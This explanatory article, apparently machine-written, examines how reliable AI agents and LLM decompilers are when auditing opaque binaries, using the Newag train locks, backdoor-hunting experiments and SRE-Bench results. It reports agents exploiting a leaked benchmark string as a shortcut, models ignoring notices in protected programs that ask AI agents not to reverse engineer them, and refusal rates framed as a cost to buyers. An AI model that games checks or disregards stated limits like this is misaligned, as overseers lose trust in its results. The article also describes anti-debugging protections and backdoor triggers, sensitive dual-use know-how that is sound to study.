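# How far AI-generated audits of opaque software can be trusted

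## What an AI software audit claims, and what trusting it means

An AI software audit is a report, written by an AI system, on what a computer program contains and does. The auditor is usually an agent, which is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini) that repeatedly calls software tools and reads their output until it finishes a task. The programs that most need such an audit are opaque, meaning that they come only as machine code or source code, with no documentation explaining how they work.

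Engineers call the underlying skill reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does, and how, from the program alone. It is slow, and few people are good at it. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the central difficulty as moving from recovering a program's form to understanding its meaning. It lists hallucination and weak reproducibility among the reasons language models are still immature at reverse engineering.

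### From source code to binary, and part of the way back

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust. They divide it into files and functions (named blocks that each do one job) and choose names that other programmers will understand. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code, a long series of numbers that encode very small operations, such as copying a value, adding two values or jumping to an address. The resulting file is called a binary, and for most commercial software the customer gets only this file.

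Compilation discards much of the information in the source code. A processor doesn't need the name `monthly_income`, or the programmer's declaration that a value is a date and not a price (its type), so the compiler can drop both. Vendors often remove any names that remain, which leaves a stripped binary. The compiler also rearranges the program for speed. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual changes: the compiler copies the body of one function into another, writes out loops as repeated blocks and reorders instructions. Because of the copying, two functions in the source may be one in the binary.

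Two kinds of tool turn machine code back into something more readable. A disassembler translates it almost mechanically into assembly, with one readable line per instruction. A decompiler has the harder task of producing approximate source code. Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, and Radare2 are free tools for this work, and IDA Pro is a commercial one. Here is a fragment of a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, that Grabowski and colleagues planted in a network program. The last line comes from the source code of a near-identical backdoor in the same article.

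```
machine code    ba e0 00 00 00
assembly        mov edx, 0xe0
decompiled      FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1)
source          option_find(mess, sz, 224, 1)
```

The number 224 still appears, written as `0xe0` in the base-16 notation these tools use. It identifies the message field that carries the attacker's command. The name `option_find` was lost, so the decompiler made up a label from the function's address. A reader of the third line has to work out from the function's behavior that it looks something up.

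The quality of the reconstruction depends on the tool and the original language. Grabowski and colleagues tested two decompilers on Caddy, a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the file and gave incorrect results, while IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. An agent that reads an incorrect decompilation is analyzing code that differs from the program it is supposed to audit.

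All of this is static analysis, the study of a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching which files it opens, what it sends over the network and what values it holds in memory. Static analysis can reach code that almost never runs, while dynamic analysis shows what the program actually did, but only on the inputs someone tried.

### The Polish trains

Humans carried out the best-known recent audit of an opaque program. In spring 2022 a Polish repair firm, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), finished the million-kilometre overhaul of an Impuls 45WE train and could not get it to move. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS had followed the manufacturer's manual, which ran to about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors. A second train failed in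 the same way, and so did another Impuls at a workshop in Szczecin. The manufacturer, Newag, had lost its bid for the overhaul contract. SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and hired members of Dragon Sector, a team known from hacking competitions.

The team had no documentation for the on-board computer, and the official software kit could load programs onto it but could not read them out. They found a debugging interface, copied the memory byte by byte and improved Ghidra to handle the unusual processor. They compared memory from working and stuck trains and found values that were set in one group and zero in the other. Then they ran the computer on a desk. It ran long enough to show whether it would power the inverters before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. In their conference talk, *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, team members Redford, Q3K and MrTick date the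 first unlocking to August.

It took months more to find out why the trains had stopped. The code compared the train's GPS position with boxes of coordinates drawn around repair workshops, and disabled the train after it had spent at least ten days inside one. Other code locked a train when a component's serial number changed. One train reported a compressor failure if the day was 21 or later, the month 11 or later and the year 2021 or later. Because the program tests day and month separately, the condition holds only in late November and late December each year. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that train 31WE-015 follows this pattern: it locks on 21 November, recovers on 1 December, locks again on 21 December and recovers on 1 January. In all, the team examined 29 trains and found behavior outside the official instructions in 24.

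Newag disputes the whole account. In its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), the company denies ever introducing anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains, and says it has no motive because maintenance is about 5% of its business. Its spokesman told Woźniak that no such function exists in "the source code we have" and hinted that the hackers might have altered the software. But Woźniak points out that Newag, in its copyright suit against SPS and the researchers, concedes that they installed no modified software. Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. In February 2024, Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor, told parliament about a criminal investigation into whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains. Three more trains locked up in June 2025, according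 to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*.

The spokesman's statement about the source code could be true and the trains would still lock, because a train runs a binary, which can differ from the source code kept in an office. This is the reason to audit binaries. Doing so by hand took experts hundreds of hours in this case, which is the reason to try automating it.

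### An agent's audit, step by step

Michał Kowalczyk, one of the Dragon Sector researchers, later joined Grabowski and colleagues to test whether AI agents can do this sort of work. They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave agents the binaries along with Ghidra, Radare2 and some smaller tools. One run, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 examined the web server lighttpd, took less than five minutes and was structured like most such audits.

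The agent first identified the main binary and the 26 libraries (files of shared functions) that it uses. It searched the readable text in these files for words such as `shell` and `backdoor` but found nothing. Then it listed the functions that each library imports. One library imported `popen`, which runs a command as if it had been typed at a terminal. This suggested a backdoor, but only weakly, since a server can have legitimate reasons to start other programs. The agent used Radare2 to find the function that calls `popen`, which was `li_check_debug_header`, and decompiled it. The function looks in each incoming request for a header named `X-Forwarded-Debug`, runs whatever the header contains and sends the output back. Before writing its report, the agent checked that other code in the program calls this function, to rule out the possibility that it was unused code.

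The finding was right, but the run was easier than it looks because the function's name had survived in this library, and a "debug header" function that runs commands is suspicious. The final test was also static. The agent could have shown the backdoor working by starting the server and sending it a request with the header, but it didn't.

The same loop can fail even when every tool works. In dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, Claude Opus 4.6 found the correct function and saw that it ran a shell command. It assumed the program was running an administrator's script, as it normally does, and never traced the command text to its source, a packet that any client on the network could send. Someone who reads only the final report cannot tell whether the program is clean or the audit missed a problem in this way.

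### Four kinds of claim

An audit report is a set of audit claims, single statements that can be true or false of the program. These claims need quite different evidence, so reliability should be judged for each claim rather than for the report as a whole. In an invented example, a city buys a benefits calculator, supplied only as a binary, which reads a claimant's file and computes a monthly payment. An agent audits it and reports, among other things, the following.

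| Kind of claim | What the agent reports about the invented calculator |
|---|---|
| Existence | At address `0x41a7c0` there is a rule that halves the payment if the file carries code 77, which the city's published rules do not mention. |
| Structure | The program has four modules: one reads files, one decides eligibility, one computes payments, one writes letters. |
| Flow | The claimant's income reaches a server that the vendor runs. |
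| Absence | Nothing else in the claimant's file leaves the city's computers. |

The existence claim comes with a witness, meaning a concrete input, code location or execution record that lets someone else confirm a claim. If an engineer looks at the given address and finds the rule, that confirms that it exists, however erratic the agent was in the rest of its work. A witness can also help show that a claim is false. In one run by Grabowski and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would execute the text given to its `max-cache-ttl` option as a command. The claim was specific enough to check against the source code, where the program only parses the option as a number. Finding instructions at an address shows only that they are present. To show that the rule takes effect, the engineer would run the calculator on two files that differ only in code 77 and compare the payments.

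Inspecting a single address in the binary can't settle the structure claim. Another engineer might divide the same binary into six modules without being wrong, and the compiler has blurred the boundaries between modules. The analyst also chooses the names in such an account. BadCyber notes that the researchers supplied the variable and function names in the published train code. A structure claim becomes testable when it implies something further, for example that a change to the eligibility rules will not affect the payment module.

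A flow claim describes a series of steps, and it is false if any step is missing. The program has to read the income from the file, pass it from function to function and put it into a network message. A recording of one run, with a known income figure visible in the outgoing message, would prove the claim. In one of the trains, the on-board computer sent its lock status to a device connected to a GSM modem. The analysis established the flow up to that point, but the code on the train can't show whether anyone received the data.

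Claims of absence are the hardest to establish, for a logical reason. Write P(x) for "x is a way for other claimant data to leave". One example is enough to prove that such a way exists, ∃x P(x). A list of examples can prove that none exists, ∀x ¬P(x), only if the list is complete, and a single counterexample disproves it. Even if the agent attached a thousand addresses to its fourth claim, they would show only that nothing leaks at those addresses. Running the program has the same limit. The compressor condition in train 31WE-015 is true on 21 days of the year, so a test on a random day would miss it about 94% of the time. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input at once, but under assumptions that also need checking.

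Absence claims are easy to overlook because a word like "only" is enough to make one. "The calculator sends income data to the vendor" is a flow claim. "The calculator sends only income data to the vendor" adds an absence claim, which the witness for the flow claim doesn't support. Good human analysts make absence claims too. Railway Technology quotes Dragon Sector as stating that nobody can update the Impuls software remotely. That may well be true, but the GPS coordinates, which anyone with the memory dump can find, are not evidence for it.

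### Trust as a probability

Trusting an audit claim to some degree means assigning a probability that it is true, given how the auditor produced it and what checks it has since passed. Trust in this sense applies to each claim rather than to the auditor. An agent's claim about the rule at `0x41a7c0` can deserve a high probability while the same agent's claim that no other data leaves the program deserves a low one. The probability also depends on the circumstances. A workshop with two trains that won't run has more reason to believe a report of a hidden lock than a buyer who routinely screens every program.

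The required probability depends on what someone means to do with the claim. Suppose acting on a true claim gains B and acting on a false one loses C. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when the probability p that the claim is true satisfies pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If a city engineer can check the code 77 claim in an hour, and a true claim would save 40 hours of searching, the engineer should check it if its chance of being true is better than 1 in 41, about 2.4%. If a city lawyer wants to accuse the vendor in public, and a false accusation would lose perhaps ten times what a true one gains, the lawyer needs about 91%, so an agent's unsupported claim may be enough for the engineer but not for the lawyer.

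Which claim matters also depends on how the audit is used. SPS needed to know which stored values to change, and it could confirm it had the right ones when the train moved. The copyright court has to consider whether the researchers corrected errors, because European case law, as Woźniak explains, lets a lawful purchaser decompile a program for that purpose. Newag argues that they corrected none, because they changed a stored setting and left the program as it was. The prosecutors in Kraków have to find out whether anyone deceived the trains' users, so they need to know who put the locks there and why, which they can't learn from an address in the binary.

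## Recovered source code: readable is not the same as equivalent

An auditor who has only a binary mostly reads reconstructed source code, and can't tell from reading that code alone whether it behaves the same way as the binary.

### Why the original text is gone

Compilers turn many different source texts into the same machine code. If `x` is an unsigned integer, a programmer can double it by writing `x * 2`, `x + x`, or `x << 1`, which shifts the binary digits one place to the left. An optimizing compiler will normally emit the same instruction for all three, so someone who has only the instruction can't tell which one the programmer wrote. If C(s) is the binary that the compiler makes from source text s, a decompiler that starts from binary b can at best find some member of the set {s : C(s) = b}. For a stripped binary, this set includes every version of the program that differs only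 in its variable names and comments.

In *SoK*, a systematization of decompilation research, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the practical goal of decompilation as a readable program that does the same thing as the original. The precise term for doing the same thing is behavioral equivalence. Two functions f and g are behaviorally equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where f(x) covers the value the function returns and everything it changes in memory, in files or on the network. One input that gives different results disproves equivalence, but even a million matching results don't prove it, because equivalence means that no differing input exists.

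Classical decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays (the decompiler in IDA Pro) follow fixed rules and leave visible gaps where those rules can't recover something. Ghidra writes `undefined4` for four bytes whose type it can't determine. Hex-Rays writes `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` for the four bytes that begin 40 bytes after the address `a1`. Such code is unpleasant to read and compilers often reject it, but it mostly keeps the operations of the binary, at least for programs written in C. (Ghidra's incorrect output for Caddy came from a Go program.) A language model that cleans up the Hex-Rays expression might write `claim->income`. A stripped binary contains neither word, so the model has guessed both from context, and a later reader can't tell the guessed parts of the code from the recovered ones. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes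 this as a change from visible unknowns to confident inventions.

### A rewrite that passes every test

Liu and colleagues give an example from ExeBench, a public collection of C functions with test inputs. The function `decode6` converts a running number `v` into a position (x, y) on a grid. It fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever width is left over. Slightly condensed, the original does this:

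```
D = 6;
col = v / (6*height);
maxcol = (width-4) / 6;
if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; D = width - 6*maxcol; }
w = v - col*height*6;
*x = col*6 + w%D;
*y = height-1 - w/D;
```

LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced clean code in which one comparison had changed. With the variable names made uniform, the difference is:

```
original         if (v / (6*height) >= maxcol)
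LLM4Decompile    if (v >= maxcol*height*6)
```

For non-negative `v` and positive `height`, the two conditions are mathematically equivalent, because the rewrite multiplies both sides by 6 × height, but they can give different results on a computer because a signed 64-bit integer can't exceed 2⁶³ − 1, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. With v = 0, width = 10¹⁰ and height = 10⁹, `maxcol` is 1,666,666,666 and the product should be about 10¹⁹, but it overflows to about −8.4 × 10¹⁸. Zero is greater than that, so the rewritten function puts the first cell into the last band and returns roughly (10¹⁰, −2 × 10¹⁸), while the original returns (0, 999,999,999).

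Grids ten billion columns wide are rare, but another model, SK2Decompile, went wrong on small numbers because it used a single variable for both the constant 6 and the band width `D`. For v = 100, width = 16 and height = 8, the original code computes `col` = 2, which is the last band. It then sets D = 16 − 12 = 4, computes w = 100 − 2 × 8 × 6 = 4 and returns (12, 6). SK2Decompile's version uses 4 instead of 6 in that product, so it computes w = 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36 and returns (8, −2), which is in a row that doesn't exist.

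Both rewrites compile and pass all ten tests that come with `decode6`, but those tests only use arguments between 0 and 124 and never reach the last band. On 100 inputs that Liu and colleagues generated, SK2Decompile's version matched the original 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. The raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched all 100 times.

A wrong type can do similar damage even when the logic is unchanged. Thirty-two binary ones represent 4,294,967,295 if the type is unsigned and −1 if it is signed, so the check `if (len < 100)` rejects the value in the first case and accepts it in the second. If a model writes `int len` where the program had `unsigned int len`, the recovered code contains a vulnerability that the program does not have. The opposite mistake would hide a real one.

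### What the scores measure

Researchers have no common way of scoring recovered code. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 metrics in 22 papers. The table defines five of the main ones and shows how each can mislead.

| Measure | Definition | Wrong code that does well | Right code that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompilation | A compiler accepts the code | Both rewrites of `decode6` | Ghidra output with an undefined placeholder type |
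| Re-execution | The compiled code gives the expected result on every supplied test | Both rewrites of `decode6` | Correct logic with the arguments in the wrong order |
| Edit similarity | 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits between the two texts and n the length of the longer one | `>` in place of `>=` | The original with new variable names |
| Readability gain | Score on a readability index, minus the score of the classical decompiler's output | Any fluent but wrong function | The classical decompiler's output itself, which gains zero |
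| Byte match | The original compiler, with the original settings, turns the code back into the same bytes | None, given the same surrounding data | Equivalent code for which the compiler picks other instructions |

Edit similarity can score an incorrect version of a program higher than a correct one. Suppose the original contains the 24-character line `if (age >= 65) return 1;`. Replacing `>=` with `>` changes the result for 65-year-olds but scores 1 − 1/24 = 0.96, while renaming `age` to `param_1` doesn't change the behavior but scores 1 − 6/28 = 0.79.

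Byte match is the only measure in the table that can certify equivalence, but it requires the compiler and settings that the vendor used, which an auditor may not know. Re-execution checks only the behavior its tests cover. Decompile-Eval, the benchmark in *Self-Constructed Context Decompilation with Fined-grained Alignment Enhancement* (2024), consists of 164 short programming problems and reuses the test cases that came with them. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) scores readability, recompilability and functionality separately for five decompilers on 640 binaries.

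A recovered function can compile on its own even if its signature is wrong. The signature states the function's name, its arguments and their types, and the type of its result, and an error in it appears only when other code calls the function. Kohli and colleagues therefore count a function as recompiled with its interface only if it also compiles together with a caller. They find that language models are better at writing code that compiles than at recovering the correct signature, and that the usual recompilation rate doesn't show this difference.

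A compiler can also accept code that cannot run. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o-mini replaced an incomplete call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error()`, a function that didn't exist. The compiler only issued a warning because the code was being built as a shared library, and the code failed at run time.

### How often the behavior survives

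Gao and colleagues tested recovered source code for 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. They put each recovered function back into its program in place of the original, ran the program on stored inputs and checked whether every branch went the same way the same number of times. The decompiler Hex-Rays produced code that compiled for 58% of functions and passed this check for 42%. When GPT-4o rewrote the Hex-Rays output, the figures were 56% and 35%. For the specialized model MLM, they were only 32% and 20%, yet a language model acting as judge rated its code far more readable than the Hex-Rays code. A function that takes the right branches but computes a wrong amount can still pass the check. The models date from 2024, so the numbers are useful mainly as a baseline.

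Kohli and colleagues tested newer methods under more conditions. They compiled 500 C functions from ExeBench for nine processor architectures at five optimization settings, with and without symbol names, which makes 45,000 samples. Agent4Decompile, which sends compiler and test errors back to the model for repair, did best of the eight methods, passing the tests on 58% of samples. FidelityGPT came second with 35%. But Agent4Decompile's code was hardly more readable than Ghidra's, with a gain of 0.05 compared with 0.42 for FidelityGPT. The repair step may be the reason. In a smaller experiment, a single round of compiler feedback raised the pass rate from 47% to 59%, but the model added defensive code to get past the compiler, and the readability gain shrank by 18%.

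Optimization does more harm than stripping. Agent4Decompile's pass rate fell from 64% on unoptimized code to 54% at the most aggressive setting for speed, whereas stripping lowered it by one percentage point. This makes sense because stripping doesn't change the program's operations. Stripping had a larger effect on LLM4Decompile working from Ghidra's output, lowering its pass rate from 29% to 23% and removing nearly all of the readability gain. The type of processor also matters. Agent4Decompile passed on 64% of samples for ordinary desktop processors but on about 40% for the microcontrollers common in small devices.

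Outside C the results are much worse. Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 translate 50 of the C functions into five other languages, compiled the translations and asked an open model, Gemma 4, to recover the source code. After a round of compiler feedback, 95% of the recovered Rust functions compiled but only 1% passed the tests. For C++, 100% compiled and 12% passed. Most failures in these two languages were signature errors, which can stop the test program from calling a function even when its body is correct. The pass rates therefore probably understate what a human reader could learn from the code, although an auditor still needs the signature because it shows what data a function receives and returns. Recovering C from the same binaries worked better. The pass rate was 27% for programs originally in C++, 29% for Fortran and only 10% for Rust, compared with 59% for C.

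The test results may overstate how well these methods work, because ExeBench is older than the models and could be in their training data (contamination). But the comparison used mid-sized open models, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

Recovered code that passes its tests but is still wrong is more dangerous than code that fails to compile or fails a test, because the auditor gets no warning. Liu and colleagues took 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every supplied test and compared them with the originals on many generated inputs. At least 4.9% behaved differently on some input, and about three quarters of those gave a different result without crashing. For one system on one benchmark, the share that behaved differently reached 13%.

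They also took 291 functions from real software libraries, with no tests supplied. In the table, GLM-5.2 is a large general-purpose model, and DeGPT-Qwen is a system that edits Ghidra's output in place. Among the functions that compiled, the last column shows the share that matched the original on every input tried.

| System | Compiles | Matches the original | Matches, if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
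| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 99% |
| Ghidra, then DeGPT-Qwen | 74% | 69% | 93% |
| Ghidra, then LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 96% |
| Hex-Rays, then GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 from assembly | 41% | 28% | 68% |

Compiling harder functions explains only part of LLM4Decompile's lower match rate. Its rewriting produced a match for 42 functions where Ghidra had none, but lost the match for 77 others. Systems that rewrote more tended to break more. Among functions that compiled, 53% of those containing an invented field, type or function call diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. The inventions may not cause the divergence, since difficult functions may lead to both. An auditor can still use them as a warning sign, and can find them by comparing the names in the clean version with those in the decompiler's output.

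The worst result for a security audit comes from 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, but in 25 of those cases the input that crashes the original no longer crashed the rewrite. Raw Ghidra output had no such cases. An auditor looking for the flaw in one of those 25 rewrites could read every line correctly and still report that the function is safe. An agent can use a model's clean version to navigate the code, but it should check any claim against the decompiler's output or the machine instructions before reporting it.

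### Names and types

The names in recovered code are also claims about the program, although a compiler ignores them. *REBENCH* (2026) measures how well language models recover names and types from stripped binaries. Won, Ma and Jin compiled each program twice, with and without its symbols. They used the version with symbols to record the variable and type at each byte of a function's working memory. They then decompiled the stripped version and looked up the original variable and type at each position. Researchers commonly decompile a binary that still has its symbols and hide the names afterwards, which makes the task too easy because the decompiler has already used the symbols. Without them, it may split one record with three fields into three unrelated variables.

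The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of true answers that it found. On 40,000 functions, the best of seven models reached 0.38 for function names on older 32-bit Intel processors and 0.16 on 64-bit ones. For variable names on 64-bit processors, the best score was 0.21 without optimization and below 0.07 with it. No model exceeded 0.06 for types. All seven were small open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current agents. The type score also requires an exact match, which is hard to achieve because many types in real programs have names that their programmers made up.

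The name score, by contrast, is lenient. Accepting synonyms is reasonable, since two developers rarely choose the same name for a function, but the scoring rule also gives `get_file_name` 0.8 as an answer for `extract_trim_name`, even though the original name doesn't mention a file. An auditor who trusts such a name may look for file access in the wrong place or decide that the function needs no further reading.

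### Intezer's reconstructions

All these experiments score one function at a time, unlike SRE-Bench, a benchmark of whole-program understanding. In November 2026 the security company Intezer tried to rebuild whole programs with stronger agents. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Intezer's agents rebuilt source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco Talos attributes to the hacking group Turla. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ran the workflow. Intezer required the code to be readable, comparable to human work, free of bundled third-party libraries, compiled only from what the agents had written, and identical in behavior to the original.

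The backdoor has the most detailed results. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled to a file of 296,960 bytes, against 291,840 for the original. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the files 92.8% similar. Intezer itself calls this "a statement about shape", and the score may overstate how well the agents reconstructed the backdoor. The rebuilt file has 1,072 functions, which averages about three lines of new source per function. Many of them are therefore probably standard code that the compiler adds to any such program, which would match whether or not the agents had understood the backdoor.

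Intezer checked behavior separately by translating each rebuilt function and its original into the same readable intermediate language and comparing the two. This goes well beyond a similarity score and could catch a changed comparison like the one in `decode6`. It is still a static comparison, and two different functions will look alike if the translation drops the distinction between them. Zorz doesn't report how many functions passed.

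Zorz gives no comparable figures for Slack or Finder. The rebuilt Finder has gaps in its handling of online-only files, sync status and actions that depend on other macOS services. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the team to add text autocompletion, which shows that people can use and modify the code. But Slack's own server isn't available for download, so the agents wrote a substitute based on Slack's documentation and the real program's network traffic. Agents therefore built both ends of the connection. If they misunderstood a message in the same way on both sides, the rebuilt program would run without an error but still differ from the real one.

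## Understanding what a whole program does

An agent that finds the word "lighttpd" in a binary can describe most of the program without reading its functions, because the source code of that web server is public and language models have almost certainly trained on it. The description would be mostly right, but it would describe the public version and leave out any backdoor that someone had added to this copy. To find the backdoor, the agent has to work out what this copy does from its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 probably missed the backdoor in dnsmasq because it recognized the program instead of analyzing it.

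Recognition also distorts measurements of accuracy. If a model has trained on a test program, its high score may come from memory, and a city can infer little from it about the model's accuracy on a benefits calculator that no model has seen. OpenAI dropped a standard programming test partly because of such contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Even vague familiarity helps in reverse engineering, because an agent that recognizes a program as a compressor can look for features typical of compressors.

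### Nineteen private programs

SRE-Bench, introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), tests models on 19 programs covering five kinds of software. To keep the programs out of models' training data, the team had reverse engineers write them from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours. The programs average about 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go, and none borrows from a public project. The team keeps them private and runs the test itself for anyone who wants a model's score.

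| Domain | Programs | What the program is | What the agent has to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | The client half of a private, encrypted protocol | A program that takes a live server through the protocol's stages in at most 64 messages |
| File format | 4 | A compressor that comes without a decompressor | A decoder that restores six archives byte for byte |
| Game | 4 | A 20-floor dungeon game | Recorded moves that trigger six hidden behaviors |
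| Malware | 4 | A harmless imitation of a malicious program | A cleanup tool that undoes six kinds of damage and spares the user's own data |
| Firmware | 3 | The built-in software of an invented microcontroller | Commands that gain control of the device in six steps |

Sixteen of the programs exist in 16 versions each. Eight versions cover every combination of three choices: optimized or not, stripped or not, and with libraries built in or kept separate. The other eight are optimized and stripped, and each adds a different set of protections against analysis. The three firmware programs have two versions each, which brings the total to 262 binaries (16 × 16 + 3 × 2). Each binary has six tasks, for a total of 1,572 tasks.

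The agents get Ghidra, Radare2, a debugger and other standard tools. The grader runs whatever the agent delivers. A decoder passes only if it restores the archive, so a well-written but false explanation gets no credit. The game tasks most resemble the problem of the Polish trains, because the agent has to find behavior that ordinary use never triggers.

The team also used agents to look for shortcuts in unfinished versions. In one early build, the internal name of a hidden behavior was left in as readable text, and an agent found the trigger with a text search. The team removed the text and added a check that blocks any later build with a similar leak.

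Even an agent with a perfect score has done less than an audit requires. Every game contains hidden behaviors, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a game that has none. An agent can also complete all six tasks while misunderstanding other parts of the program. In the network programs, large parts of the code are deliberately irrelevant to the tasks.

### Scores with and without limits

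A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks. In the public setting, eight models ran in the same simple agent software, with up to 500 steps and six hours for each binary. Any safeguards the models had against misuse were on. Some runs produced nothing to grade, mostly because the model refused the task or filled its context window (the amount of text it can hold at once). The table shows six of the eight models.

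| Model | Solved | Share of gradable binaries | Share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 262 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 262 | 0% | 0% |

The last column counts a missing result as a failure, as does the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench*. That figure is more useful to a buyer who wants to audit software with the public version of a model, since a refusal leaves the buyer without an audit. When Astra did not refuse, it averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary, compared with $42.50 and 88 minutes for Sol.

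Astra produced no gradable result for any game or firmware binary, so its 82.3% is based only on the 181 results from the other three domains.

The AI companies also tested five models internally, using their own agent software and no safeguards or budget limits. Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries on a single attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same two figures. On the same two measures, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.8% and 68.7%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 53.9% and 61.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic employees co-authored the benchmark and have an interest in good scores, but the grader runs each submission, which leaves little room for lenient scoring.

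Games were Astra's weakest domain here. Its success rate on a single attempt was about 68% for games overall, but only 36% for the game written in Rust and 62.5% for the one in Go. It was above 80% for every other combination of domain and language. Mythos 5.1 never fully solved the Rust game. These are probably the most relevant numbers in the benchmark for someone who suspects a hidden rule in a program, and the public results for Astra omit them.

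The same model can score very differently depending on how someone runs it. Without limits, Sol solved 5.8% of binaries on one attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at the maximum. Adding one sentence to explain how the grader judges the malware cleanup raised Opus 5.5's score from 76.3% to 82.1%. An audit report should therefore state the effort setting, limits and instructions as well as the model, because the model's name alone gives readers little basis for estimating reliability.

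Model names also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### How much familiarity and size matter

Spence and colleagues checked whether their expensive precautions were necessary. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the decoding task on the eight unprotected versions of each of three compressors. The first compressor was new but only about 1,100 lines long. Both models solved all eight versions, in seven minutes or less and for at most $1.60 on average. The second was gzip, a widely used public compressor, with about 200 lines changed. Both models again solved all eight, in about ten minutes and for under $3. The third was SRE-Bench's own large compressor. Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 only three, and an average run took more than 90 minutes and cost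 $24 to $31.

Both models would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of small new programs or of familiar programs. But the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar code, because SRE-Bench's compressor is probably harder than gzip even for someone who has never seen either. It combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction.

The gzip result also shows that an agent can recognize a program and still notice a change to it. The models had to get the 200 altered lines right, or their decoders would have failed. But in dnsmasq, nothing visible went wrong when the agent relied on what the normal program does. So if an agent identifies a binary as a known open-source program, an auditor should require it to show where the binary differs from the public version and test the result.

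### Missing names and deliberate protections

Stripping the names hurt weak models much more than strong ones. The four weakest models in the public setting lost 50% to 71% of their scores, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%. Astra scored about 5.4 out of 6 with or without names. A likely reason is that names help an agent decide which of a program's many functions to read.

Optimization made almost no difference to the four strongest models. In the function-by-function tests by Kohli and colleagues, optimization lowered performance more than stripping did, but those tests required producing source code that compiled and ran. An agent can understand what an optimized function does without being able to rewrite it as valid C. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that hosts the project, takes the small effect of optimization as a sign that agents rely on "pattern-matching over genuine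 semantic reasoning". That interpretation is hard to defend for Astra, which also doesn't depend on names and writes working decoders for formats it has never seen.

Vendors can do more than remove names. In SRE-Bench's protected versions, the program is encrypted in the file and decrypts itself only when it runs. An ordinary protection checks for a debugger and exits if it finds one, so an analyst can defeat it by deleting the check. SRE-Bench's protections instead mix the result of the check into the decryption key. A program under observation computes the wrong key and fails to decrypt its own code, so the analyst has no single check to delete.

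These protections cut Sol's average score on otherwise identical binaries from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each point it scored cost about 1.5 times as much on protected binaries.

Much of Fable's drop in the public setting probably came from its safeguards, the simpler agent software or the limits on steps and time, rather than a lack of ability. In the internal tests, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards, solved 53.9% of unprotected binaries on one attempt and between 50% and 53% under each of the eight protection settings. A regulator who tested only the public version would have concluded that these protections were enough to stop Anthropic's model.

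The team also put notices in some protected programs asking AI agents not to reverse engineer them. Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized within one step that the notices did nothing, and in one configuration the notice made the protected code easier to find.

### Choosing among four attempts

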